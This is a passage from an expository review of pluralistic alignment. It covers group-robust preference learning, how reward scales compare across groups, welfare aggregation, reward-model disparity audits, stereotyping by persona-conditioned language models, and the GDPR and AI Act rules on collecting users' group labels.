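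For a small group, the estimate is unreliable and takes many training runs. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) use nested cross-validation in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*. They divide a group's data into several parts, set each aside in turn, choose and train the best of several candidate models on the rest, and record its loss on the part they set aside. They choose the candidate by a second round of cross-validation inside the first, because a model's loss is misleadingly low on the data used to select it. With five parts at each level and three candidates, this takes 5 × (3 × 5 + 1) = 80 training runs per group.

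An estimate that is too high understates a group's excess loss. Konti and colleagues therefore subtract a margin for uncertainty from the estimate. The margin is wider for smaller groups, which tends to give them more weight. They tested the method on medical data, grouping patients by which tests they had taken. It cut the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with rival methods, but it also included a new way of sharing information between groups, so the improvement was not due to excess loss alone.

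When many members of a group judge the same two replies in preference data, their vote share gives the lowest possible loss directly. This still requires a fair number of voters. With ten voters and a true split of 55–45, the estimated loss is on average about 0.05 too low.

### Whether rewards are comparable between groups

Loss measures how well a model predicts a group's preferences, but a developer may care more about how good the replies are for the people who receive them. MaxMin-RLHF instead trains for the group with the lowest average reward. Comparing average rewards across groups assumes that a reward of 5 means the same for one group as for another, which the data do not establish. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility.

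*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that even a complete ranking of all possible policies would not determine the scale of a person's rewards or a constant added to all of them. Suppose a policy gives group A an average reward of 6 and group B an average of 5. Adding 2 to all of group B's rewards changes none of its choices, but group A now has the lower average. Scale matters too, since doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total (*Policy Aggregation*, 2024).

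The Bradley–Terry model scales rewards by how consistently annotators choose, so a reward gap of 2.2 always means a 90% chance of choosing the higher-reward response. A careful annotator therefore appears to have stronger preferences than a careless one with the same tastes.

Asking for ratings does not solve the problem, because people use rating scales differently. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) notes that on a scale from 0 to 100, one person may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. *PEBS* (2026) describes the same habits among people who rate chatbot replies. Showing everyone the same examples of the best and worst possible answers might align their scales in machine translation, where some answers are wrong, but it is harder to think of such examples for consoling the bereaved.

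A developer can instead rescale each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1. This treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, which is a moral decision and sometimes a poor one. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant had the higher average reward because it mattered so much to 20% of customers. After rescaling, leaving it out averages 0.8 and mentioning it averages 0.2.

Voting rules do not require people's rewards to be on a common scale. *Policy Aggregation* ranks a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less, then combines these ranks across people. Like the rescaled rewards in VPL, the ranks do not record how strongly anyone feels.

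Measuring each group against its own best outcome helps only partly. If a group gets 5 and could have had 8, the ratio of best to actual reward is 1.6 in any unit, but adding 10 to every reward changes it to 18/15, or 1.2. The difference stays at 3 after the addition but changes with the unit. Only the group's position between its worst and best outcomes stays the same in both cases, and comparing groups by this position assumes that every group has the same amount at stake.

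More feedback per person can recover some of the missing information. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), two comparisons per annotator can identify the mix of types if preferences have a suitable structure. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### How much welfare comparisons can miss

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that people's utilities share a common scale and ask how much a developer loses by seeing only their choices. In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and a person whose utilities for two replies are u₁ and u₂ chooses the first with probability σ(c(u₁ − u₂)), where c is the same for everybody and sets how consistently people choose. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the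 average utility that the method's policy achieves, in the worst case over all populations, so 1 is the best possible value.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Let c be 5, and suppose that 20% of users value one reply at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the remaining 80% value that reply at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always choose their preferred reply. The majority's preference is weak, so they choose another reply over it only 62% of the time, and the overall vote is a tie. The other replies also tie with each other, so the comparisons don't show which reply the minority prefers. That reply has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, so a policy that picks one of the others has a distortion of 2.5.

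With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(c/2) · (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)),

which is 1.08 for c = 1, 2.5 for c = 5 and 5.0 for c = 10. The more consistently people choose, the less their choices reveal about strength of feeling. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a vote, achieves this limit. For ordinary RLHF, Gölz and colleagues found a distortion of at least about c when c is large, and one that can grow exponentially with c when the policy must stay near the reference policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* cites a more favourable 2026 result by Oko and colleagues. If the developer caps extreme rewards and draws both replies from the reference policy, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to c.

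### A guarantee for every named group

A policy can have no distortion for the population and still serve a minority badly. Suppose people value a suitable reply to the bereavement prompt at 8 and an unsuitable one at 2. Always giving the secular reply then gives a higher average value than always giving the other. But Group B gets 2 when it could get 8, so its own distortion is 8/2 = 4.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* compares every named group with the best fixed mixture of replies for that group. The paper argues that group-robust preference optimisation controls the largest loss but guarantees little for the other groups, any of which may do far worse than it could, like the united group above. The paper's method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, bounds the distortion of all the groups at once. With enough data, each group's bound approaches the formula above, and it approaches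 1 for a group whose members share a favourite reply that the policy is allowed to give every time.

Separate training for each group would achieve this if nobody belonged to two groups. A religious Brazilian woman belongs to at least three and can receive only one reply. Treating every combination as a group of its own would turn ten attributes into as many as 1,024 learning problems, most with few people. The method instead keeps one mixture of replies and one weight for each named group:

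1. When a user arrives, combine the mixtures of all the groups the user belongs to, according to their weights.
2. Have the user compare two replies.
3. In each of those groups, shift the mixture towards the winning reply, and raise the group's weight if its mixture would have done better than the combined one.

The final policy is the average over all rounds. Its guarantee covers religious users, Brazilians and women, but not religious Brazilian women unless the developer names them as a group too.

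Adding groups raises the error bound only slightly, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Small groups are a bigger problem, as they are in group-robust preference optimisation, because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group.

For the main test, the researchers took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person in the training set. The six overlapping groups were everyone and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. A second study had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table gives the average distortion of the worst group:

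| Policy | Coffee | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, same policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Serving the coffees at random was better for the worst-served group than using a policy learned from the whole population's preferences, because that policy raised the average at the expense of several groups. Random choice did badly in the synthetic study partly because two of the six answers were false.

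Neither study used cultural data, and each covered a single question with a short list of options, whereas a chatbot has to generalise across prompts. The researchers also chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average. The main test assumed perfectly consistent choices, for which the theorem gives no guarantee, though the advantage was similar with noisy choices (1.09 against 1.27 for coffee). The researchers also treated people's rescaled ratings as utilities that can be compared between people, which is the premise in dispute.

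### Averaging, priority and levelling down

Even with perfect measurements, a developer needs a reason to put the worst-served group first. The best-known argument for maximising the average instead is the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. It assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences should too, and that society should be indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. It follows that society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use this theorem to justify such sums in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*.

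Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person should get, so counting everyone equally on a common scale needs a further argument. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that even people who accept Harsanyi's ideal may often do better in practice with a different rule.

The case for giving priority to worse-off people starts from the premise that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the recipient is. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses a family of welfare functions that can express this priority to any degree. The family can be written as the average of uᵖ/p, where u is a person's utility and p is at most 1, with ln u replacing uᵖ/p at p = 0. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values give more priority to people with less utility.

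For each of three replies in the bereavement example, the table shows the utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the reply's actual utilities across the two groups. The secular reply has a utility of 8 for group A (80%) and 2 for group B, while each of the other two has the same utility for both groups.

| Reply | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 6.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 2 |
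| Secular and religious comfort | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Vague | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A mild priority for worse-off groups still selects the secular reply, but a stronger one selects the reply that offers both kinds of comfort. Max-min is the extreme case, where any gain to the worst-off group outweighs any loss to the others, as long as they remain better off than that group.

Utilitarians object that utility already measures how much a reply matters to someone, so giving extra weight to the worst off counts the same need twice. Defenders of priority answer that the size of a benefit is a separate fact from how well off its recipient is. But their argument is about how people's lives go, and a group that a chatbot serves badly may be well off in other ways. Max-min also needs a stronger comparison between people than averaging does. Adding a constant to one group's rewards never changes which policy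 has the highest average, but it can change which group is worst off. As a compromise, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising the average while limiting the harm to any group.

Developers who aim to shrink the gap between groups face what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then replacing the secular reply with one that both groups value at 2 is an improvement in at least one respect, even though group A falls from 8 to 2 and group B stays at 2. Egalitarians can reply that a change may be better in one respect but much worse overall, or that unequal treatment by a shared public service is unfair even when removing it helps nobody.

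Max-min ranks the outcomes with and without the change equally, because the lowest utility is 2 in both. When the worst-off groups tie, leximin compares the next-worst group. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) includes a rule of this kind among its ways of combining rewards.

### An audit that measures the gap

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, audited nine open reward models with PRISM. They computed how often each model gave the higher score to the reply a person had rated higher, averaged this agreement rate within each group, and defined the disparity as the difference between the highest and lowest group averages. They did this for nine attributes, including age, education and English proficiency. Across the nine models, the disparity was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion, 3 to 8 for location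 and 1 to 6 for gender.

The gap between the highest and lowest group scores tends to be larger when there are many small groups. One model had a 10.1-point gap for religion that was not statistically significant, while another had a highly significant 5.1-point gap for location. Agreement rates also have the same weakness as raw loss, because a group whose members disagree with each other will have a low rate under any model that gives everyone the same scores.

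Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group and scored the answers with a reward model. Among the religious categories, non-religious answers received the highest average reward, and Buddhist, folk-religion and Muslim answers received the lowest. Because GPT-4o wrote the answers, the scores may partly reflect how well it imitated each group.

Their repair, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM), fine-tunes a reward model on pairs of such answers that it had scored differently. It minimises

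(1 − λ) · average of (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))² + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where y₁ and y₂ are answers written for different groups, θ₀ holds the original parameters and λ sets how strongly training preserves them. With λ at 0, a model that gives every answer the same score would be optimal, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

The disparity measure would also improve under that failure. Suppose a model agrees with one group 70% of the time and another 60%, and a developer replaces half its verdicts with coin tosses. Agreement falls to 60% and 55%, so the gap halves even though the model now agrees less often with both groups.

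FaRM reduced the average disparity of a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model from 5.5 points to 3.1, but the model's scores on four standard tests of reward models fell by 5 to 11 points. Disparity fell by a similar amount in a smaller Gemma model, which lost 3 to 6 points on the tests. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for groups the models had served poorly and fell slightly for some they had served well, so FaRM reduced disparity partly by improving results for the poorly served groups.

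### Whom to ask when feedback is scarce

A developer can also help a badly served group by collecting more feedback from it. As *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) points out, a developer can oversample a group to learn about it accurately without giving its interests extra weight in the objective.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human labels for 20% of comparisons and has a language model guess the rest. A person's utility here is the accuracy of the labels that represent them. The method estimates how wrong each guess is by consulting three other models, and then asks for the label with the largest gain in welfare, which is approximately

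estimated error × the person's weight × (the person's current utility + 0.5)^(p − 1).

The weight lets the developer favour a target group, and a lower p favours people the guesses represent badly. With the target group's weight doubled and p at −5, the average utility for synthetic African personas was 90.2 out of 100, compared with 85.5 for choosing labels at random. For the worst-represented tenth, it was 87.1, compared with 81.8 for random choice.

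The two priorities conflicted. With p at 1, doubling the target group's weight raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 points, but it used over a third of the labels on a tenth of the people and lowered results for the worst-represented tenth. Reducing p to −5 recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points for the worst-represented tenth.

Policies trained on these labels recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought. The priorities had little effect on these policies. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues varied the priorities, each utility measure changed by at most 0.13 points for people in the training data, while using their method instead of random selection gained at least 0.37 points. The training experiments used synthetic personas and preferences. The researchers used real answers, from four regional subsets of OpinionQA, only to test the choice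 of labels.

Like raw loss, the estimated error doesn't separate a wrong guess from a person's own inconsistency. If the guess is 50%, the estimated error is 0.25 whether the other models put the true probability at 50% or 90%. But asking the person helps correct the guess only in the 90% case, because someone at 50% has no settled preference and answers at random. Subtracting the error due to the person's inconsistency leaves the squared difference between the guess and the other models' estimate, which is 0 in the 50% case and 0.16 in the 90% case.

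## When conditioning on a group becomes stereotyping

A developer can protect the worst-served group and still misjudge many of its members, because a group label indicates only what is typical of the group. Stereotyping means applying a group's typical preference to a member regardless of evidence about that member. It doesn't require ill will, or even a false belief about the group.

If a member of group B in the bereavement example writes that they have never believed in God and the model still offers them a prayer, the model is stereotyping, even though nine in ten members of group B would have chosen the spiritual reply. Two other faults often accompany stereotyping, though any of the three can occur alone. A model that puts the figure at 99% instead of 90% exaggerates the difference between the groups. A model that portrays a group's members as stupid or dangerous produces demeaning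 content, and some of the reward models that Elle audited favoured such text.

### Why a label alone leads to it

Suppose two groups of equal size differ in how much they like religious language. On a scale where 0 means indifference, the average preference is +1 in one group and −1 in the other. Within each group, preferences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.

The variance within each group is 2² = 4. Each group's average lies 1 away from the overall average of 0, so the variance between groups is 1. Group membership therefore explains 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of the variance in preferences.

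A model that knows only the label minimises its average squared error by guessing the group's average, so it guesses +1 for everyone in the first group. About 31% of them lean the other way. Knowing the label reduces the typical error only from 2.24 to 2.

A reward model trained on these people's choices would still reflect the 31%, but a policy strongly optimised against it would exaggerate each group's majority preference, as in the bereavement example. Nearly a third of each group would then almost never receive the reply they prefer.

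Evidence about a person should change the guess. Suppose each answer a user gives equals their real preference plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. After k answers, the best guess is

(group average + sum of the k answers)/(k + 1).

For a member of the first group whose real preference is −2, the guess starts at the group's average of +1. It moves on average to −0.5 after one answer and to −1.25 after three. Starting from the group's average is not stereotyping in itself, but it becomes stereotyping if the guess stays at +1 as the answers come in.

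If a group-conditioned reward model knows nothing about a user beyond the group label and the prompt, the prompt is its only source of evidence that the user differs from what is typical of the group. The model will learn to weigh that evidence against the label only if its training pairs include people whose messages go against what is typical of their group.

### Seven models and a thousand survey respondents

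Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether language models pull individuals towards their group. They sampled 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 questions, five from each of 11 topics. Seven models had to answer in three conditions:

- with no information about the user;
- with a profile that included age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status;
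- with a conversation of up to five turns, in which a simulated user asked for career or investment advice. GPT-5 wrote the user's messages from the same kind of profile.

Accuracy is the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over people. The homogenisation rate is the share of users for whom

distance(predicted answers, group's typical answers) < distance(real answers, group's typical answers).

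A group's typical answers are its median answers to each question. Zhong and colleagues calculated the rate separately for six demographic attributes and averaged the results. As a human baseline, they replaced the prediction with the answers of another member of the same group, which were closer to the typical answers about 50% of the time.

In the table, the accuracy figures for conversations are averages over the two topics.

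| Model | Accuracy: no information | Accuracy: profile | Accuracy: conversation | Homogenisation: profile | Homogenisation: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
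| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |

Profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven models. The two models that were least accurate without a profile gained the most, and the best score with a profile was barely higher than the best score without one. Six models had homogenisation rates above 50%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 69%, even though the profile made it less accurate. In both model families with two sizes, the larger model had the higher rate.

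A high rate could mean that a model gives everybody bland, middling answers. To check, Zhong and colleagues ran permutation tests, shuffling the group labels among people 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. For five models, the real rate was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled rates on all six attributes, so the pull was towards the person's own group in particular. Qwen2.5-7B cleared this threshold on three attributes and Llama 3.1 8B on one. The tests detect an effect of group but don't measure its size, so bland answers may still account for part of the 83%.

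The results also show that a model can homogenise individuals without exaggerating group differences, or the reverse. GPT-5.1 homogenised 81% of users but slightly understated the differences between groups, putting them at 0.95 times their real size. QwQ-32B exaggerated those differences by a factor of 1.77, but its answers varied within groups about as much as people's did.

### Moving away from the group without getting closer to the person

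The homogenisation rate is hard to interpret. In the two-group example, the best guess from the label has a rate of 100% because it lies at the group's average. Copying the preference of a random group member has a rate of 50%, but it doubles the average squared error from 4 to 8. Any model that gives its best guess under uncertainty will tend to score above 50%, so the human baseline is not a target for an accurate model. A low rate also does not prove that a model treats people as individuals. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate and the lowest accuracy with a profile, probably because it made little use of the profile.

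The study's most hopeful result is that replacing the profile with a conversation lowered the homogenisation rate for every model, with the average falling from 66% to 44%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact list of attributes leads a model to rely on a group prototype, while a conversation surrounds the same attributes with details specific to the person.

However, five of the seven models were less accurate with a conversation than with a profile, and four were less accurate than with no information at all. GPT-5.1's rate fell to 21% after career conversations and 44% after investment ones, but its accuracy was also lower after the career conversations (0.54 against 0.57), so its answers had moved away from the group's without getting closer to the person's. The conversations are unlikely to have revealed much about anyone's values, because GPT-5 wrote them from demographic profiles.

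Zhong and colleagues also tested four models on 80 real conversations from PRISM. Three of the models gave answers further from the groups' typical answers after a real conversation than after a profile. But the test measured only distance from those typical answers, so it doesn't show whether the models' answers were closer to the participants' own views.

The effect of a conversation also depended on the model. GPT-5.1 homogenised 81% of users when given only three turns of a career conversation and 24% when given all five. DeepSeek-V3's rate began to fall after the first turn, while Qwen2.5-72B's was still 73% after five.

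In a final experiment, the researchers kept GPT-5.1's profile of each user and added statements based on the user's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. Homogenisation rose from 81% to 93%. The researchers suspect that the statements reinforced the demographic signal, because values and demographics are correlated. The statements may also have made the answers more accurate, but the homogenisation rate does not measure accuracy.

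### How far this applies to trained reward models

The study prompted language models with a description of a person. None had learned from the choices of the groups concerned, so they relied on associations from their earlier training. A group-conditioned reward model learns from the group's own preference pairs, so it should at least represent the group more accurately.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to answer survey questions as people with given demographics would, and measured how much of the variance in the answers each attribute explained. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Some exaggeration is expected when a model must give a single answer. In the two-group example, best guesses vary only between groups, so the group explains 100% of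 their variance. But the models also exaggerated when they could give a probability for each answer, and the more capable models did no better.

Chen and colleagues also built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On questions from the World Values Survey, it predicted an individual's exact answer 39% of the time, compared with 17% to 25% for models that gave a single answer. A reward model trained on plenty of choices from each group would resemble the table more than the prompted models. The table reflects the groups' real tendencies, but it gives everyone with the same profile the same answer. Training on real preferences can therefore correct a model's false picture of a group without stopping the model from stereotyping its members.

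*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) provides the closest test to a reward model's task, because its models had to judge texts. It used ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy from Orlikowski and colleagues' collection. For each text, it compared the probabilities that 23 models gave to five possible ratings with the ratings that each demographic group gave.

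Naming a group helped models without instruction tuning match every group better. Among instruction-tuned models, it improved the match with White raters and men, but worsened it with Black raters, Asian raters and women. It worsened the match most on offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' scores were 0.052 above the overall average, and naming the group raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's scores were only 0.003 above the average, but naming women raised the models' scores by 0.039. The human figures are rough because each text had about six ratings in total.

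A reward model built from an instruction-tuned model may start out with the same associations. The groups that supply the fewest preference pairs have the least data to correct them, so small minorities face the greatest risk.

Researchers could test a trained reward model for stereotyping by adapting the preference reversals described earlier. They would keep the prompt, the replies and the group label fixed, and add a sentence in which the user describes their own beliefs. If that sentence should change which reply is better but the model still scores the same reply higher, the model is stereotyping.

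### Better descriptions of the person

A different wording might avoid a stereotype that a bare label triggers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of giving five models an identity. For example, a prompt could say "You are a Hispanic woman", call the person Ms. Garcia, or present the same facts as interview questions and answers. The models then described themselves in writing as that person.

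Descriptions of Middle Eastern people often used words such as "faith" and "Muslim", and those of Black people often used "resilience" and "strength". Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic people were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other ethnic groups. Names and the interview format reduced all these patterns.

The improvement in predicting opinions was smaller. For the best model, the interview format reduced the average distance between its predictions and a group's real survey answers from about 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the group explicitly. Using names made no visible difference to that model's average. Changing the wording of a prompt can make a model's portrayal of a group less crude, but it adds no evidence about the individual. Names can also introduce errors, as when some surnames common among Black Americans led the models to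 describe people living in France.

Telling a model not to stereotype does not reliably help. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction as a baseline. For two of three models, the diversity of answers within groups was less realistic with the instruction than with a plain demographic profile.

The researchers' own method, LifeMem, gives the model a person's life history. It uses Understanding Society, a British study that has surveyed the same people repeatedly, and turns each person's earlier answers into statements about events in their life. For each new question, LifeMem retrieves the five most relevant events, favouring recent ones. It also trains a small set of extra parameters for each person and updates them after every survey round. The researchers excluded the test questions from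 the life histories.

The LifeMem study simulated 100 people over 15 rounds. Compared with using a demographic profile, LifeMem reduced the gap between simulated and real diversity within groups by 25% to 37%, depending on the model. Giving the models random events reduced the gap by 11% to 13%, so part of the improvement may come from more varied prompts. Removing either the retrieved events or the personal parameters made the results worse.

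All the measures in this experiment compare distributions of answers, so a model could reproduce a group's diversity and still assign the religious answers to the secular members. To match answers to individuals, a developer would also need far more information than most chatbot users provide. Even with that information, models may make people too alike. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a GPT model information about each individual's behaviour and found that the simulated people still resembled each other more than real people did. The model barely separated the groups, so it lost individual differences without stereotyping by group. The paper attributes this result to the models' architecture, but a best guess based on incomplete evidence would also vary less than real answers do.

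### Ignoring the group also makes assumptions

A model that ignores groups altogether must still favour some reply, and its default will suit some people better than others. When Occhipinti and colleagues gave their models no profile, the models' judgements were closest overall to those of White and college-educated raters. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) found that models' replies to users with no stated identity were most like their replies to people described as middle-aged, native-born, Caucasian, politically centrist or atheist. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons has the same problem.

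In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly against treating every group alike. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 relied on the idea that identical treatment is fair. One of their counterexamples is an American shop that forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads. The shop may forbid a baseball cap, but the law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab, so a model that treats the two the same gets the law wrong.

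Their benchmark has 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them the same. One score measures how often a model recognises a difference that matters, and the other falls when the model differentiates between groups where it should not. Efforts to reduce bias can raise the second score and lower the first. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) adds that an identity-blind default can perpetuate historical disadvantages.

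These arguments show that a model needs to know about groups, but not that it should assume a member shares the group's typical preference. The law on hijabs applies to any employee who wears one for religious reasons, and a model can apply it without guessing what a particular Muslim woman believes or wears.

### A secular user in a religious country

The World Values Survey asks people how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an average of 6.7 for the United States, 6.4 for Slovakia and 2.8 for China, with standard deviations of about 3.4, 3.3 and 2.5. The paper describes the United States as highly religious and Slovakia as moderately religious, but in a sample with equal numbers of Americans and Slovaks, country would explain only about 0.2% of the variance in answers. For Americans and Chinese people,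 it would explain about 30%, so most of the variation would still be within countries.

Suppose that 70% of people in a religious country would choose the spiritual reply to the bereavement prompt, and that a model's default is secular. When a user from that country writes that their father has died, following the country label serves 70% of such users and fails the secular 30%, while ignoring it does the reverse. Following the label is better on average, but the mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people. A secular user who receives an unwanted prayer may also receive unsuitable advice about marriage, alcohol or raising children.

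Now suppose the user says they haven't attended a service since childhood, and that secular people in this country are ten times as likely as religious people to say so. The odds that the user is secular rise from 30:70 to 300:70, or a probability of about 81%. A model that treats the label as a starting point would now give this user the secular reply, but would still give the spiritual one to a compatriot who had said nothing. A model that stereotypes would give both of them the spiritual reply. A model that ignores the country would give both the secular reply, which suits this user only because the default happens to match their views.

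The secular user's country can also matter for practical reasons. They may have to arrange a religious funeral, or tactfully tell relatives that they will not lead the prayers. A reply that ignores the country could miss these needs, and one that infers the user's beliefs from it would answer the wrong question. *CultureConverse* (2026), a system for simulating conversations in East and Southeast Asia, makes this distinction in its instructions. They separate religious identity from strict observance, and allow a secular person to attend religious festivals socially without being bound by religious rules.

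A reward model trained on pairs labelled only by country would struggle to learn this distinction. If people from a religious country prefer a reply that explains local funeral customs and also offers a prayer, developers cannot tell from those choices which part they valued. Developers would need pairs in which a reply has only one of these features, judged by users who had said something about their own beliefs.

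Evaluations can hide stereotyping or reward it. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) points out that the usual group averages and comparisons of distributions ignore disagreement within groups. In *LUCid* (2026), a benchmark for personalisation, an AI judge checks whether a reply fits the "likely norms, values, and sensitivities" of a person of the user's religion. A reply recommending a wine to a Muslim who drinks could fail that check, even though the user asked for the recommendation.

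*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) proposes a method for steering models towards a country's values, but warns that a system must never infer a person's values from their nationality. It recommends using any preferences the person has stated, and treating strong disagreement among a country's survey groups as a reason to abstain or refer the decision to someone else. These measures would protect the secular user. But if a religious user hasn't stated their beliefs and the model has to reply anyway, it uses its default, and a secular default would be wrong for 70% of people in this country.

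## Declaring, inferring or avoiding a group identity

A model can serve a secular user in a religious country only if it has some evidence about that user. A developer can ask for a group label, guess the group from the user's name or writing style, or ask what the user prefers. The choice affects how much people must reveal, how useful the information is, and how easily someone can manipulate the system.

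### What each method asks people to reveal

| Method | Annotators, during training | Users, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model or DPL | Only their choices | Nothing |
| Group-conditioned reward model, GR-DPO or GR-IPO | Their group | Their group |
| Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback | Every named group they belong to | The same |
| Worst-group training of one shared policy | Their group | Nothing |
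| MaxMin-RLHF | Which choices came from the same person | Nothing |
| VPL | Which choices came from the same person | A few choices |

Asking users to declare a group identity matters more than asking annotators to do so, because an annotator who would rather not state a religion can turn the job down, while a user who declines loses the benefit of the method.

Developers may not need to ask users which groups they belong to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* assumes that a user's groups are visible during both training and use, and notes that chatbots with user accounts already hold custom instructions, settings and saved memories. But someone who once asked for Ramadan recipes may not expect the developer to classify them by religion.

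### The case against compulsory declaration

If a chatbot required every user to state an ethnicity and a religion before it would answer, it would create a record of both. A leak or a government demand could make that record dangerous for a convert in a country that punishes apostasy. Only some labels carry this risk, and only in some places. Few people are endangered by saying they live in Canada, for example. But the developer often can't tell who is in danger, because the people most at risk may have hidden their beliefs from everyone around them. These people also have the strongest reason to lie, so the data about them would be the least reliable.

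The form would also force a choice on people with several identities, such as someone who keeps both a Hindu mother's festivals and a Catholic father's. A different form could partly fix this. Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback accepts overlapping groups, so this user could tick both boxes, though they would still have to choose from the groups the developer listed.

Finally, a system may keep using a label after the user's reason for giving it no longer applies. A user who ticks "Muslim" to get halal recipes may not want the label to affect an answer about divorce, and may later leave the religion and forget that the label is still on the account. This matters less if what the user says later can override the label.

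These premises make a strong case against requiring a label as a condition of service and against keeping one indefinitely, but they don't show that asking for one is wrong.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats several of these labels as special categories of personal data. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, among other things, because, according to Recital 51, doing so could create significant risks to fundamental rights. Country of residence, the label most experiments use, is not on the list, so it is the easiest to collect lawfully.

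The most relevant exception to the prohibition is explicit consent for one or more specified purposes, though EU or national law can make consent insufficient. Consent under the GDPR must also be freely given, which is hard to reconcile with a compulsory form. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists further exceptions, including one for research and statistics that could matter to researchers who build preference datasets. The UK's version of Article 9 keeps the prohibition and the exception for consent.

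Since 27 July 2026, the EU's AI Act has given developers a further basis for using sensitive data. Article 4a, *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, added by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. The law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the permission extends beyond providers of high-risk systems. This is important here because many chatbots are not high-risk. While the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked for a narrow scope and strong safeguards, the National Law Review reported.

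An audit of whether a reward model serves Muslims worse than Christians fits this permission well. Training to reduce the worst-group loss might count as correction, though the wording doesn't settle this. Choosing each user's replies by their religion is a different purpose and would probably still need explicit consent. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act leaves the GDPR unchanged outside Article 4a and one other article.

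### A group that nobody records

The permission to look for bias matters because nobody can check whether a model serves a group badly without a record of who belongs to it. Suppose a reward model agrees with 70% of the choices made by most users but only 50% of those made by a religious minority that forms 5% of the population. Its overall agreement is 69%. A developer who sees only that figure cannot tell that the model does no better than chance for the minority.

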